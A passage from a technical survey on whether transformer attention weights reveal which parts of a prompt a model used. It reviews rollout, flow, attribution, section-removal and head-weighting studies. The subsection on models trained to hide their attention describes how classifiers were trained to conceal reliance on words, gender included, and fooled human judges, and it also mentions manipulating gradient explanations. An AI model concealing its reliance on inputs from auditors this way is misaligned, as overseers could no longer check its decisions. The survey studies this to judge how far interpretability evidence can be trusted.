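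Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, come closer to testing whether a model uses a part of its input. They collected 300 errors that the model corrected when they changed only how they divided the image into tiles. In 59.3% of them, the model could still transcribe the needed text from the same image tokens when told what to read. In LLaVA-NeXT, they then blocked attention to the region containing that text and subtracted the effect of blocking the same number of other tokens. The net effect was to change 82.1% of answers under the tiling that gave the right answer, but only 38.5% under the tiling that gave the wrong one. The wrong answers therefore depended less on the region, although the model could still read it. The test covers one model and one kind of error.

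The remaining 38.5% is consistent with a second explanation, that the model attends to the evidence because it is relevant but uses it for something other than the right answer. One example in *SelfElicit* asks which team the footballer Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup Final. The passage says that Bayern lost the final to FC Porto, but the model answers "FC Porto". It probably used the right sentence but took the wrong name from it. Fact-checking in the belief task is similar, since the model needs the claim to check it.

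*TRACE* (2026) supports this more broadly, with results from five audio models. Instead of raw attention, it uses attribution scores, which estimate how each part of a recording contributes to the answer. Between 66.6% and 72.5% of the wrong answers still relied on the right sound. In 23.6% to 38.6% of all cases, the model relied on the right sound, but that sound's contribution favoured a wrong answer.

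Neither reading explains every error. *MM-OPD* (2026) gives examples of chart questions where the model wrote down the right values but then attended more to distracting ones and used those in its calculation. In these cases, attention is a fair clue to what went wrong.

A third possibility is that highlighting helps for another reason, so the gains don't show that the model had found the evidence and failed to use it. Darkening an image removes clutter, and markers point to the answer whether or not the model had attended to it. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) trains a highlighter to mark text for another model and improves on the best alternative by 1.08% to 5.80% on question answering and biomedical classification. Highlights can help even when they don't come from the answering model's own attention, as they also did for LLaVA-NeXT.

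Performance depends on which evidence is chosen, but attention is not the only useful way to choose it. *Look Twice* (2026) uses attention to decide which sentences to highlight and which to discard, and compares this with other ways of choosing the same amount of input. Choosing at random often reduced performance substantially, while the better methods based on word overlap or prompting were more competitive.

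### Controls that would separate them

Suppose the date sentence in the example document reads "The meeting has moved from 3 May to 10 May", and the model answers "3 May". The sentence has a RAPT of 2, as it might for a correct answer. Several tests would help to explain the error:

| Control | If the model didn't use the sentence | If it used the sentence wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the sentence, and separately to 20 other document tokens | "3 May" survives both | "3 May" changes mainly when the sentence is blocked |
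| Change "3 May" to "4 May" in the sentence | The answer stays "3 May" | The answer becomes "4 May" |
| Change "10 May" to "12 May" | The answer stays "3 May" | The answer probably stays "3 May" |

The second test is more informative than the third because it changes the words the model may have copied. Replacing only the correct answer could make it seem that the model ignored a sentence when it had in fact misused it. All three tests need many prompts, including ones the model answers correctly, because some answers change after almost any disturbance.

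Testing the third reading requires changing which sentences are marked while keeping the instruction the same. One version marks the sentences selected by attention, another marks the same number of random sentences of similar length, and a third marks the sentences that annotators chose. If random marks help as much as the selected ones, the markers or the instruction explain the gain. If the annotators' marks help most, better selection could increase the gain further.

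Splitting the errors by how much attention the evidence had received before highlighting would also help. If highlighting makes the model use evidence it had already found, it should correct at least as many errors where that attention was high as where it was low. Most of the corrections should come where attention was low if highlighting instead points out evidence the model had missed. Veikherman and colleagues made a similar split, by whether their probe had detected the evidence. Increasing attention to the object corrected twice the share of errors when the probe had detected it as when it had not.

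## Why a high attention weight need not mean the information was used

A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly, partly because a lot of computation follows after a head sets its weights. A token's weight is only one of the quantities that determine how much its content affects the answer, and RAPT doesn't measure the others.

### Short value vectors

An attention weight multiplies a token's value vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths (norms) of 0.1 and 2. The first token adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the output. The second adds a vector of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, which is five times as long even though its weight is a quarter as large.

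Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone. They write f(x) for the vector that a head would add to the residual stream if it gave token x all its attention. The token's contribution is ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and the bars mean the vector's length.

They applied this to BERT, using the passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The length of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so the correction is modest for most tokens. The main exception is the separators, for which weight and length had a correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separators contributed little despite their large weights, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to them when its function does not apply. f(x) was also shorter for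 common words than for rare ones, although their attention weights hardly differed.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on German-to-English translations in which people had marked the corresponding words. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the choice between weights and contributions.

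The same correction applies to a section. In the example prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first token receives 0.40 of the attention. Suppose its f(x) has length 0.05 and every other token's has length 1 (invented figures, for a single head).

| Section | Attention × length | Share of the total | Share ÷ token share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Document | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
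| Question | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.48 | 4.8 |

These results are close to the 0.84, 0.48 and 5.0 that came from leaving out the first token, and nobody had to decide which tokens were attention sinks. However, the calculation needs the value vectors and the output matrix as well as the attention weights.

### Information that has moved

An attention weight belongs to a position, and after the first few layers that position also holds information from other tokens. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that by the middle layers a token's vector was much less similar to its initial vector. When they shuffled the token vectors, the attention maps still seemed linguistically structured, so an orderly map is poor evidence that each position still represents its own word.

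Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both treat the vector at a position as half its previous value and half what the position has just attended to. In matrix form this is A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where W holds the attention weights averaged over heads and the identity matrix I represents the residual stream.

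In this example, a two-layer model receives three tokens: one from the document, one from the question, and the last token of the prompt. The attention weights are invented.

| | Document token | Question token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, weights at the question token | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The same row of A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights at the last token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The same row of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
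| Layer 2, weights at the last token | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The same row of A | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Rollout multiplies the entries of A along each path from the last token back to an input token, then adds up the products. Three paths lead to the document token, one directly (0.05 × 1), one through the question token (0.4 × 0.4) and one through the last token's own position (0.55 × 0.1), for a total of 0.265. The question token gets 0.295 and the last token 0.44. In layer 2, the question token has eight times the document token's attention weight, but rollout gives the two nearly equal scores.

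Flow treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from an input token to the last position. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three paths from the document token carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, so its flow is 0.55. The question token's flow is 0.5 and the last token's is 0.55. These figures add up to 1.6, so they aren't shares and can't be compared with 1/n. A section's flow also can't be found by adding up its tokens' flows, because they use some of the same pipes. The document and question tokens have a combined flow of 0.65, although their separate flows add up to 1.05.

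Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated that change with the attention the word received. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for plain weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But plain weights in the first layer reached 0.69, so reading attention before the vectors had mixed worked about as well. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, they compared attention with gradients, and no correlation exceeded 0.14.

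"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" used models without a causal mask, and it warns that with one, both attention rollout and attention flow favour early tokens. This bias appears even when every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. With three tokens and two layers, rollout from the last position then gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24. A rollout version of RAPT should therefore divide by the rollout of uniform attention instead of 1/n.

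Attention sinks make the bias much worse. Suppose every later position gives the first token 0.40 of its attention in every layer. Rollout halves this to 0.20, so each layer moves 20% of the remaining weight to the first token, where it stays because that token can attend only to itself. Over 12 layers, the first token accumulates 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, of the weight, so rollout mostly describes the sink unless one removes it first.

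Rollout has done poorly on generative models. *AtMan* (2023) compared it with a method that disturbs the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On questions about text passages, rollout scored 23.1 for how precisely it picked out the evidence, while the other method scored 73.7. On images the scores were 43.6 and 65.5, and much of rollout's total fell on the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Flow required too much computation to try. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its computation grows with the fourth power of the input length, so ten times as many tokens would take 10,000 times as much.

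Rollout also gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. If a model is about to answer either "3 May" or "10 May", rollout gives the same figures for both. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the phrase "information flow" only for what rollout calculates, not for how the vectors inside the model change. This restriction is sensible because rollout ignores value vectors and feedforward layers and assumes that every layer mixes old and new information in equal parts.

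### Contributions that cancel or go unread

Long vectors can also cancel. If one head adds (2, 0) from the document and another adds (−2, 0), each contribution has a length of 2 but their sum is zero. When Kobayashi and colleagues combine heads, they add the vectors before taking the length, which gives zero here, whereas adding the lengths would give 4. Vectors from different tokens in a section can cancel in the same way. The figures in the table for the example prompt are sums of lengths, so they are upper limits on what each section contributes.

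Even a contribution that survives may have no effect. Later layers read the residual stream through matrices that respond to some directions and not to others. If the choice between "3 May" and "10 May" depends only on the first entry of the vector, adding (0, 2) changes the vector considerably without changing the answer. The length of a contribution measures how much a head adds, but its effect depends on the rest of the model.

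### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

The dispute over attention began with experiments that compared attention weights with predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. Each vector can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

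They compared the attention weights with two measures of how much each word matters. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column is for a simpler model in which each word's vector depends only on that word. For tasks with two classes, the figures are for the first class.

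| Task | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | Simpler model, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The much higher figures for the simpler model suggest that mixing causes most of the mismatch. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance, and that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ. But on nearly every task, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, and the same noise would have affected their agreement too.

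Jain and Wallace's other experiment kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model's largest weight was on "waste". They found other weights that made the model attend to "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. In many other cases, they found weights almost as different from the originals as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, probably because a few words there are decisive. They concluded that nobody can say the model made a prediction because it attended to particular words when attending to others would have produced the same prediction.

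Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They accept that alternatives are a real problem if an explanation has to be faithful, provided a model could learn them. Alternatives don't refute an explanation that only has to be plausible, though people then have to judge its plausibility.

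"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights to see whether the task needs attention. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect) by less than 0.01. The paper dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

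Another test is to train the same model eight times from different random starting points. On short film reviews, the attention weights stayed similar. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, they varied so much between ordinary training runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights seemed less remarkable.

In the remaining two tests, which work together, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a complete model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while attending differently. They then gave various sets of attention weights to a simple network that reads each word in isolation. Weights that pick out informative words should help this network too.

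| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, even weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

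The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, and the adversary's did much worse on three of them, so the learned weights are not arbitrary. But this test measures whether the weights point to informative words, not whether the BiLSTM relied on them. Maiorca and colleagues found that, in modern models, much of an attention ranking depends on the text and is common to many models.

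The adversaries' results partly support each side. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much each adversary's attention differed from the original model's, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDb, one adversary reached 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model. On diabetes, an adversary that reached 0.646 had an F1 of only 0.690. A model can learn very different attention with no loss on some tasks but not on others, so the only way to find out is to test the particular model and task.

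Later work partly supports using attention weights as explanations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information each word vector held about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, a common type, vectors with higher weights tended to hold more of this information. Weights were a less reliable indicator with the scaled dot-product attention that transformers use. Ranking vectors by weight also failed where the weights were nearly equal, which is a reason not to read much into small differences among the low weights of hundreds of tokens in a document.

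### Removing what the model attended to most

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention identifies important words in the input. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier test by asking whether attention identifies the important vectors among those the attention layer receives. Their main models classified reviews or questions into five or ten categories, with a final attention layer over sentences. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random sentence.

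Removing the most attended sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But removing the most attended sentence left the model's chosen category unchanged in roughly 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, even though most texts had only a handful of sentences.

One reply is that the texts themselves explain this result. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it, so removing one important sentence need not change the category. Serrano and Smith make this point themselves, and their next experiment addresses it by removing items in ranked order until the category changes, which should take few removals if the ranking is good.

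Changing the model's chosen category took fewer removals when words or sentences were removed in order of attention weight than in random order, but often many more than when they were ranked by the gradient for each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models with attention over single words, the category often changed only after a large fraction of the text had been removed, long after the words with high weights had gone.

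The amount of mixing made a big difference here too. Models that combined each word with only two neighbours on either side needed far fewer removals than recurrent models did. With no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which fits their results better than either of the other two papers' titles.

### Models trained to hide their attention

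A low weight can mislead as badly as a high one. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give almost no attention to words that the models needed. Their training penalty was −λ log(1 − A), where A is the total attention on those words and λ sets the penalty's strength. A is the same quantity as a section's attention share, so these results apply directly to RAPT.

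In one task, BERT had to judge whether a film review was positive. The input also included an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence, and the review made up 45.5% of the tokens. The researchers prevented the two texts from attending to each other, so the review's content couldn't reach the Wikipedia sentence. They measured attention from the special token BERT uses for classification, averaged over heads.

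| | Attention share of the review | RAPT | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 1.30 | 90.8 |
| Training with the penalty | Below 0.001% | Below 0.00003 | 90.6 |
| Review removed | – | – | 50.4 |

The RAPT figures follow from the average shares. The model depends almost completely on the review in both cases, but after the extra training its RAPT is almost zero.

Pruthi and colleagues studied simpler models and found two of the ways a model can use words it gives almost no attention. When information could not move between words before the attention layer, the vectors of the forbidden words grew longer, which made up for their tiny weights. In recurrent networks, which can move information between words, neighbouring words carried the forbidden words' information. One such network, which identified gender from pronouns, still got over 99% of its answers right with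 the attention on the pronouns set to exactly zero.

The deception also worked on people, although only three took part. They saw predictions from a model that relied on gender to classify someone as a physician or a surgeon. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when ordinary attention was highlighted, but none when the manipulated attention was highlighted.

Hiding attention hurt performance more in translation. Reducing the attention on the corresponding source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. Spreading attention evenly gave a score of 18.5. Translation probably depends more on attention than sorting texts into two groups does, so attention can't be changed as much without hurting performance.

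Developers don't normally train models to hide their attention, so the experiment doesn't show how often attention misleads by accident. It does show that a model can use a section it barely attends to. The result also matters for audits, where a developer might benefit from misleading attention weights, and for training that rewards attention directly, as in Kang and colleagues' work with images. In such training, a model could learn to produce the rewarded pattern without using the image more.

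### The case for attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the purpose of the debate. The goal of most of these papers is to tell a developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Other methods exist for that purpose, and researchers even use them to check attention, so Bastings and Filippova ask why not use those methods from the start.

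One such method multiplies the gradient for each input by the input. Suppose a model's score is 5a + 0.5b, with a = 0.1 and b = 4. The gradients are 5 and 0.5, so the score is ten times as sensitive to a as to b. But a contributes only 0.5 to the score, while b contributes 2. In a real model, the same calculation includes every route from the input to the output, through all heads, value vectors and feedforward layers. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, so Bastings and Filippova don't accept that attention is preferable because it takes little compute.

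Adding up the products over a section's tokens and dividing by the number of tokens gives an attribution per token. This can be reported alongside RAPT, but it has no natural baseline, because some products are negative and a section's products can cancel to zero.

Some of the objections to attention also apply to attribution. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a model with a second one that dominated the gradients but left the predictions unchanged. They could then make gradient methods mark irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of", as important. Pruthi and colleagues' result is therefore not a reason to prefer gradients. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge a different weakness in methods that delete words. A text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

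Their argument is persuasive when the goal is to find out which inputs mattered. It doesn't apply to describing where a model attends, which is what RAPT is useful for, and they call research on the role of attention "perfectly justified". Attribution is the better starting point for explaining an answer, because it at least depends on which answer is being explained.

### What carries over to current models

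Most of these experiments used small classifiers with a single attention layer, so their results are weak evidence about a model with thousands of heads. The τ of 0.37 on film reviews and the 86% to 91% of decisions that stayed the same when a sentence was removed are not estimates for any current system. Those classifiers chose among at most ten categories, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith warn that with so many options almost anything might change the top choice, so a finer measure is necessary.

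The finding that uniform attention works nearly as well as learned attention also doesn't carry over to transformers. A recurrent network passes information between words before its attention layer, so it can work without learned attention weights. A transformer passes information between words only through attention. Bastings and Filippova cite similar evidence from earlier models, in which random weights hardly affected text classification but uniform weights made translation substantially worse.

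The reasons behind the results still apply to large transformers, and some apply more strongly. A BiLSTM mixes information between words once, before its attention layer, while a large transformer mixes it again in every layer. Value vectors also commonly differ greatly in length in models with attention sinks. And different attention weights can still produce the same output.

Averaging over heads and layers adds a problem that the single-layer classifiers did not have. Those classifiers used their attention weights directly to combine vectors, but a language model never uses the average over its heads. Suppose one head copies dates and gives the document 0.9 of its attention, while another tracks punctuation and gives it 0.1. If the two heads exchanged their attention patterns, the mean would still be 0.5, but the model might no longer find the date. This is the reverse of Jain and Wallace's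 experiment, which changed the weights without changing the prediction.

The average also counts every head equally. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that removed heads one at a time. The heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important, and heads that attended strongly to the next or previous word were among the least important. Averaging over layers has a similar drawback because the same position holds different information in different layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tests small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families and calls attention averaged in this way "largely descriptive".

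### Whether a section total is safer

The claim that a model gave 20% of its attention to a document is weaker than the claim that it attended most to the word "May", and in some ways easier to defend. Swapping the weights of two words in the document doesn't change the total, so disagreements about how to rank its words don't matter. Information that moves to a neighbouring word usually stays in the same section. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) similarly treats attention to the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest scores.

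Other objections also apply to section totals. Pruthi and colleagues manipulated a section total, and Serrano and Smith's weights were for whole sentences. Jain and Wallace's shuffling also affects totals. If the weights are shuffled over a whole prompt, each section's expected share of the attention equals its share of the tokens, so its expected RAPT is 1. Wherever shuffling left a prediction unchanged, the model would have produced the same output with quite different section totals.

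Mixing between sections remains a problem, but the causal mask lets information move only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the example prompt, the vectors at the instruction tokens can hold information only from the instructions, those at the document tokens from the instructions and the document, and those at the question tokens from all three sections. When the model attends to the question tokens, it may therefore be getting information from the document, while anything it gets from the instruction tokens must come from the instructions.

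This gives an upper limit for the document. Its own tokens receive 0.20 of the attention and the question's receive 0.30, so at most 0.50 falls on vectors that could contain anything from the document. Dividing by the document's token share of 0.70 gives 0.71, against the direct figure of 0.29. The true figure for document content is at most 0.71 and could be below 0.29, because the document's vectors also hold information from the instructions. The limit covers only what the heads fetch at that point. The last position may already hold the meeting date from an earlier layer, in which case a later head could give the document no attention and the answer would still depend on it. Only a test that removes or blocks the document can show this dependence.

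## Testing a reading by removing or blocking the section

The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on a section is to remove it from the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Several recent studies check attention weights against this measurement. Their results vary a lot with how they average the attention and what they compare it with.

### Measuring the effect of one section

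Run the model on the full prompt and save its answer. Then delete the section or replace it with filler, add the saved answer to the end, and run the model again to get the probability of each token in that answer. The model doesn't write a new answer (researchers call this teacher forcing), so both runs score the same words. The section's effect is

**effect = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the section)**

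Log-probabilities calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a fall of 1 nat makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the effects of removing or blocking a section tend to be larger for long answers and are hard to compare between answers. If only the meeting date matters, it is best to score the date alone, since the model could predict words like "The meeting is on" from the question.

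In the example prompt, suppose that the answer starts with a probability of 0.80 and that removing the sections one at a time has these invented effects:

| | Instructions | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-probability (nats) | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Probability of the answer afterwards | 0.65 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Attention share, corrected for the sink | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Fall per 100 tokens (nats) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
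| RAPT, corrected for the sink | 0.84 | 0.48 | 5.0 |

An attention share should be compared with the effect of the whole section, because both tend to grow with the section's length. RAPT should be compared with the effect per token. The document is seven times as long as the question, which may be why it has the largest total effect even though its RAPT is the lowest.

Here the Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) is −0.5 between RAPT and the whole-section effects. It is 0.5 both between the shares and the whole-section effects and between RAPT and the effects per token. With three sections and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so none of these figures is good evidence alone. But they do show that the wrong pairing, such as RAPT with whole-section effects, can reverse the sign of the correlation.

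Attention and effect still rank the two sections differently when both are measured per token. The instructions get 1.75 times as much attention per token as the document, but the document has five times the effect per token. The effect per token is also an average. If deleting only the 20-token date sentence had an effect of 3.2 nats, nearly all of the document's effect would come from 3% of its tokens.

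Deleting the question makes the answer less likely partly because nothing in the prompt then asks for a date. Replacing it with a different question has the same problem. The 0.2-nat effect of the instructions applies only to this answer. Instructions about tone or forbidden topics may hardly affect a date but completely change the reply to another question.

### Scoring attention against many removals

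When an input has more than a few sections, researchers need a summary of how well attention scores predict the effects of removing each section. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two. One is the top-k drop, which is the fall in log-probability after removing the k sources with the highest scores, where a source is any part of the input, such as a sentence. In the example, attention ranks the question first, so its top-1 drop is 2.8 nats. The largest possible top-1 drop is 3.5 nats.

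The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of all the sources together. It uses many random subsets of the sources, usually keeping each source with probability ½, and measures the probability of the original answer for each subset. The predicted value for a subset is the sum of its sources' scores, and the LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted values and the measured probabilities. Attention shares suit this calculation because, unlike RAPT values, they add up across sections.

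Three sections have only eight subsets, so one can test them all. The effects of removing more than one section are again invented:

| Removed | Fall (nats) | Attention share kept | Token share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Instructions | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Question | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Instructions and question | 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Document | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Instructions and document | 3.8 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
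| Document and question | 6.0 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| All three | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The attention shares have an LDS of 0.85, lower than the 0.88 from giving every section the same score and the 0.95 from using each section's share of the tokens. Removing more text usually makes the original answer less likely, and any set of positive scores predicts this. An LDS for attention therefore means little unless it is reported with the LDS for equal scores and for section lengths.

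If the document's 35 sentences are the sources instead, there are about 34 billion subsets, so sampling is the only option.

### Learning which heads to count

Researchers can also use random removals to learn how to read attention. The usual approach fits a formula for each answer, with one weight per source, to the results of 32 to 256 random removals. This is accurate, but every new answer needs a new set of runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which does the removals once per model and learns one coefficient for each attention head.

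For each head, AT2 averages a source's attention share over the tokens of the answer and multiplies it by the head's coefficient. The sum over all heads is the predicted effect of removing the source. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model, and adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

Training starts with all the coefficients equal, which is the same as plain averaging. In the earlier example of a layer with two heads, where head 1 attended only to the document, averaging gave scores of 0.30 for the instructions, 0.50 for the document and 0.20 for the question. With invented coefficients of 0.9 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2, the scores become 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04.

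Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on how Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini use a supplied context, and on how a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model uses its own earlier reasoning. AT2 consistently had a higher LDS and top-5 drop than plain averaging. Fitting a new formula for each answer takes at least 32 runs of the model to reach accuracy similar to AT2's, while AT2 takes less than half the time of one run, even when it has to recompute the attention weights.

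Plain averaging did "quite poorly" on Phi-3.5-mini. Earlier work by the same lead author found that it came close to repeated removal for some models and was very inaccurate for others, so a good result in one model is no reason to trust averaged attention in another. The most useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models, so no fixed range of layers is likely to suit every model.

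A similar method for images produced the same pattern. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, divided each image into regions and blocked attention to them during generation. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B over five kinds of task:

| Score for each region | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 |
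| Gradient with respect to the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Attention with learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Random scores have an LDS well above zero, probably because removing more regions lowers both the prediction and the probability. Average attention has an LDS only 0.09 higher than random scores. The learned method averages attention over the tokens in a region, although the effects it predicts are those of removing whole regions. If the average-attention baseline also averages over tokens, some of its weakness comes from using attention per token to predict a region's total effect.

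Both studies apply fairly directly to section figures, because they work with language or vision-language models and use attention to groups of tokens to predict the effects of removing them. However, AT2's sources were tokens and sentences within a context or a chain of reasoning. Its coefficients carried over from tokens to sentences, but the tests didn't compare system instructions with a document, and a model may process the two with different heads.

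### A shortcut that runs through option names

Removing text tests a whole section at once. Attention knockout is more selective. It leaves the text in place and blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen tokens, in some or all layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used it on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model produces one score for it at a marker token in front of it.

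In 320 questions, Khan and colleagues moved the options' names onto the wrong descriptions. Their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name instead of the description 66.9% of the time. They then blocked each marker's attention to its own option's name, four layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced the rate to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

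Khan and colleagues then compared these effects with attention. Over 13 windows of four layers, the name's attention share, averaged over heads, had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the fall in the rate. Over all 448 heads, a head's attention to the name had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of disabling that head. They call the layer result only suggestive because the windows overlap, and at most seven can be chosen that share no layers.

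The two correlations also come from different interventions. In the windows, the researchers blocked only the attention from markers to names. To disable a head, they replaced its whole output with an average, which also removed any information the head had taken from other tokens. Many heads in the same layers had overlapping functions, and disabling any single one changed the rate by at most 8.8 points. Because of this redundancy, a head's attention could describe what it reads quite well and still not predict the effect of disabling that head alone.

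The study also tests a RAPT reading directly. The question makes up 14.9% of the tokens and gets an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention in the middle layers, so its RAPT there is about 1.8. Yet blocking the markers' attention to the question changed the rate by at most 2.8 points in any window. Even when their attention to the text being classified was blocked in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names was 90.3%.

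The right option depends on the text, so the text's content presumably reaches the scores by another route. It could pass through other tokens. It could also pass through two layers that mix all the tokens, which come after the 28 layers that Khan and colleagues blocked.

Laya attends in both directions, the inputs average only 101 tokens, and all the questions are synthetic. The study gives modest support for plotting head-averaged attention by layer in a language model, and good reason not to identify important heads by their attention alone.

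### Attention scores against replaced words

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested attention to single words. They replaced a word in the prompt with a random word of the same kind and measured how much the answer changed. Then they ranked 12 words per prompt by several attention scores and compared the rankings with the measured effects.

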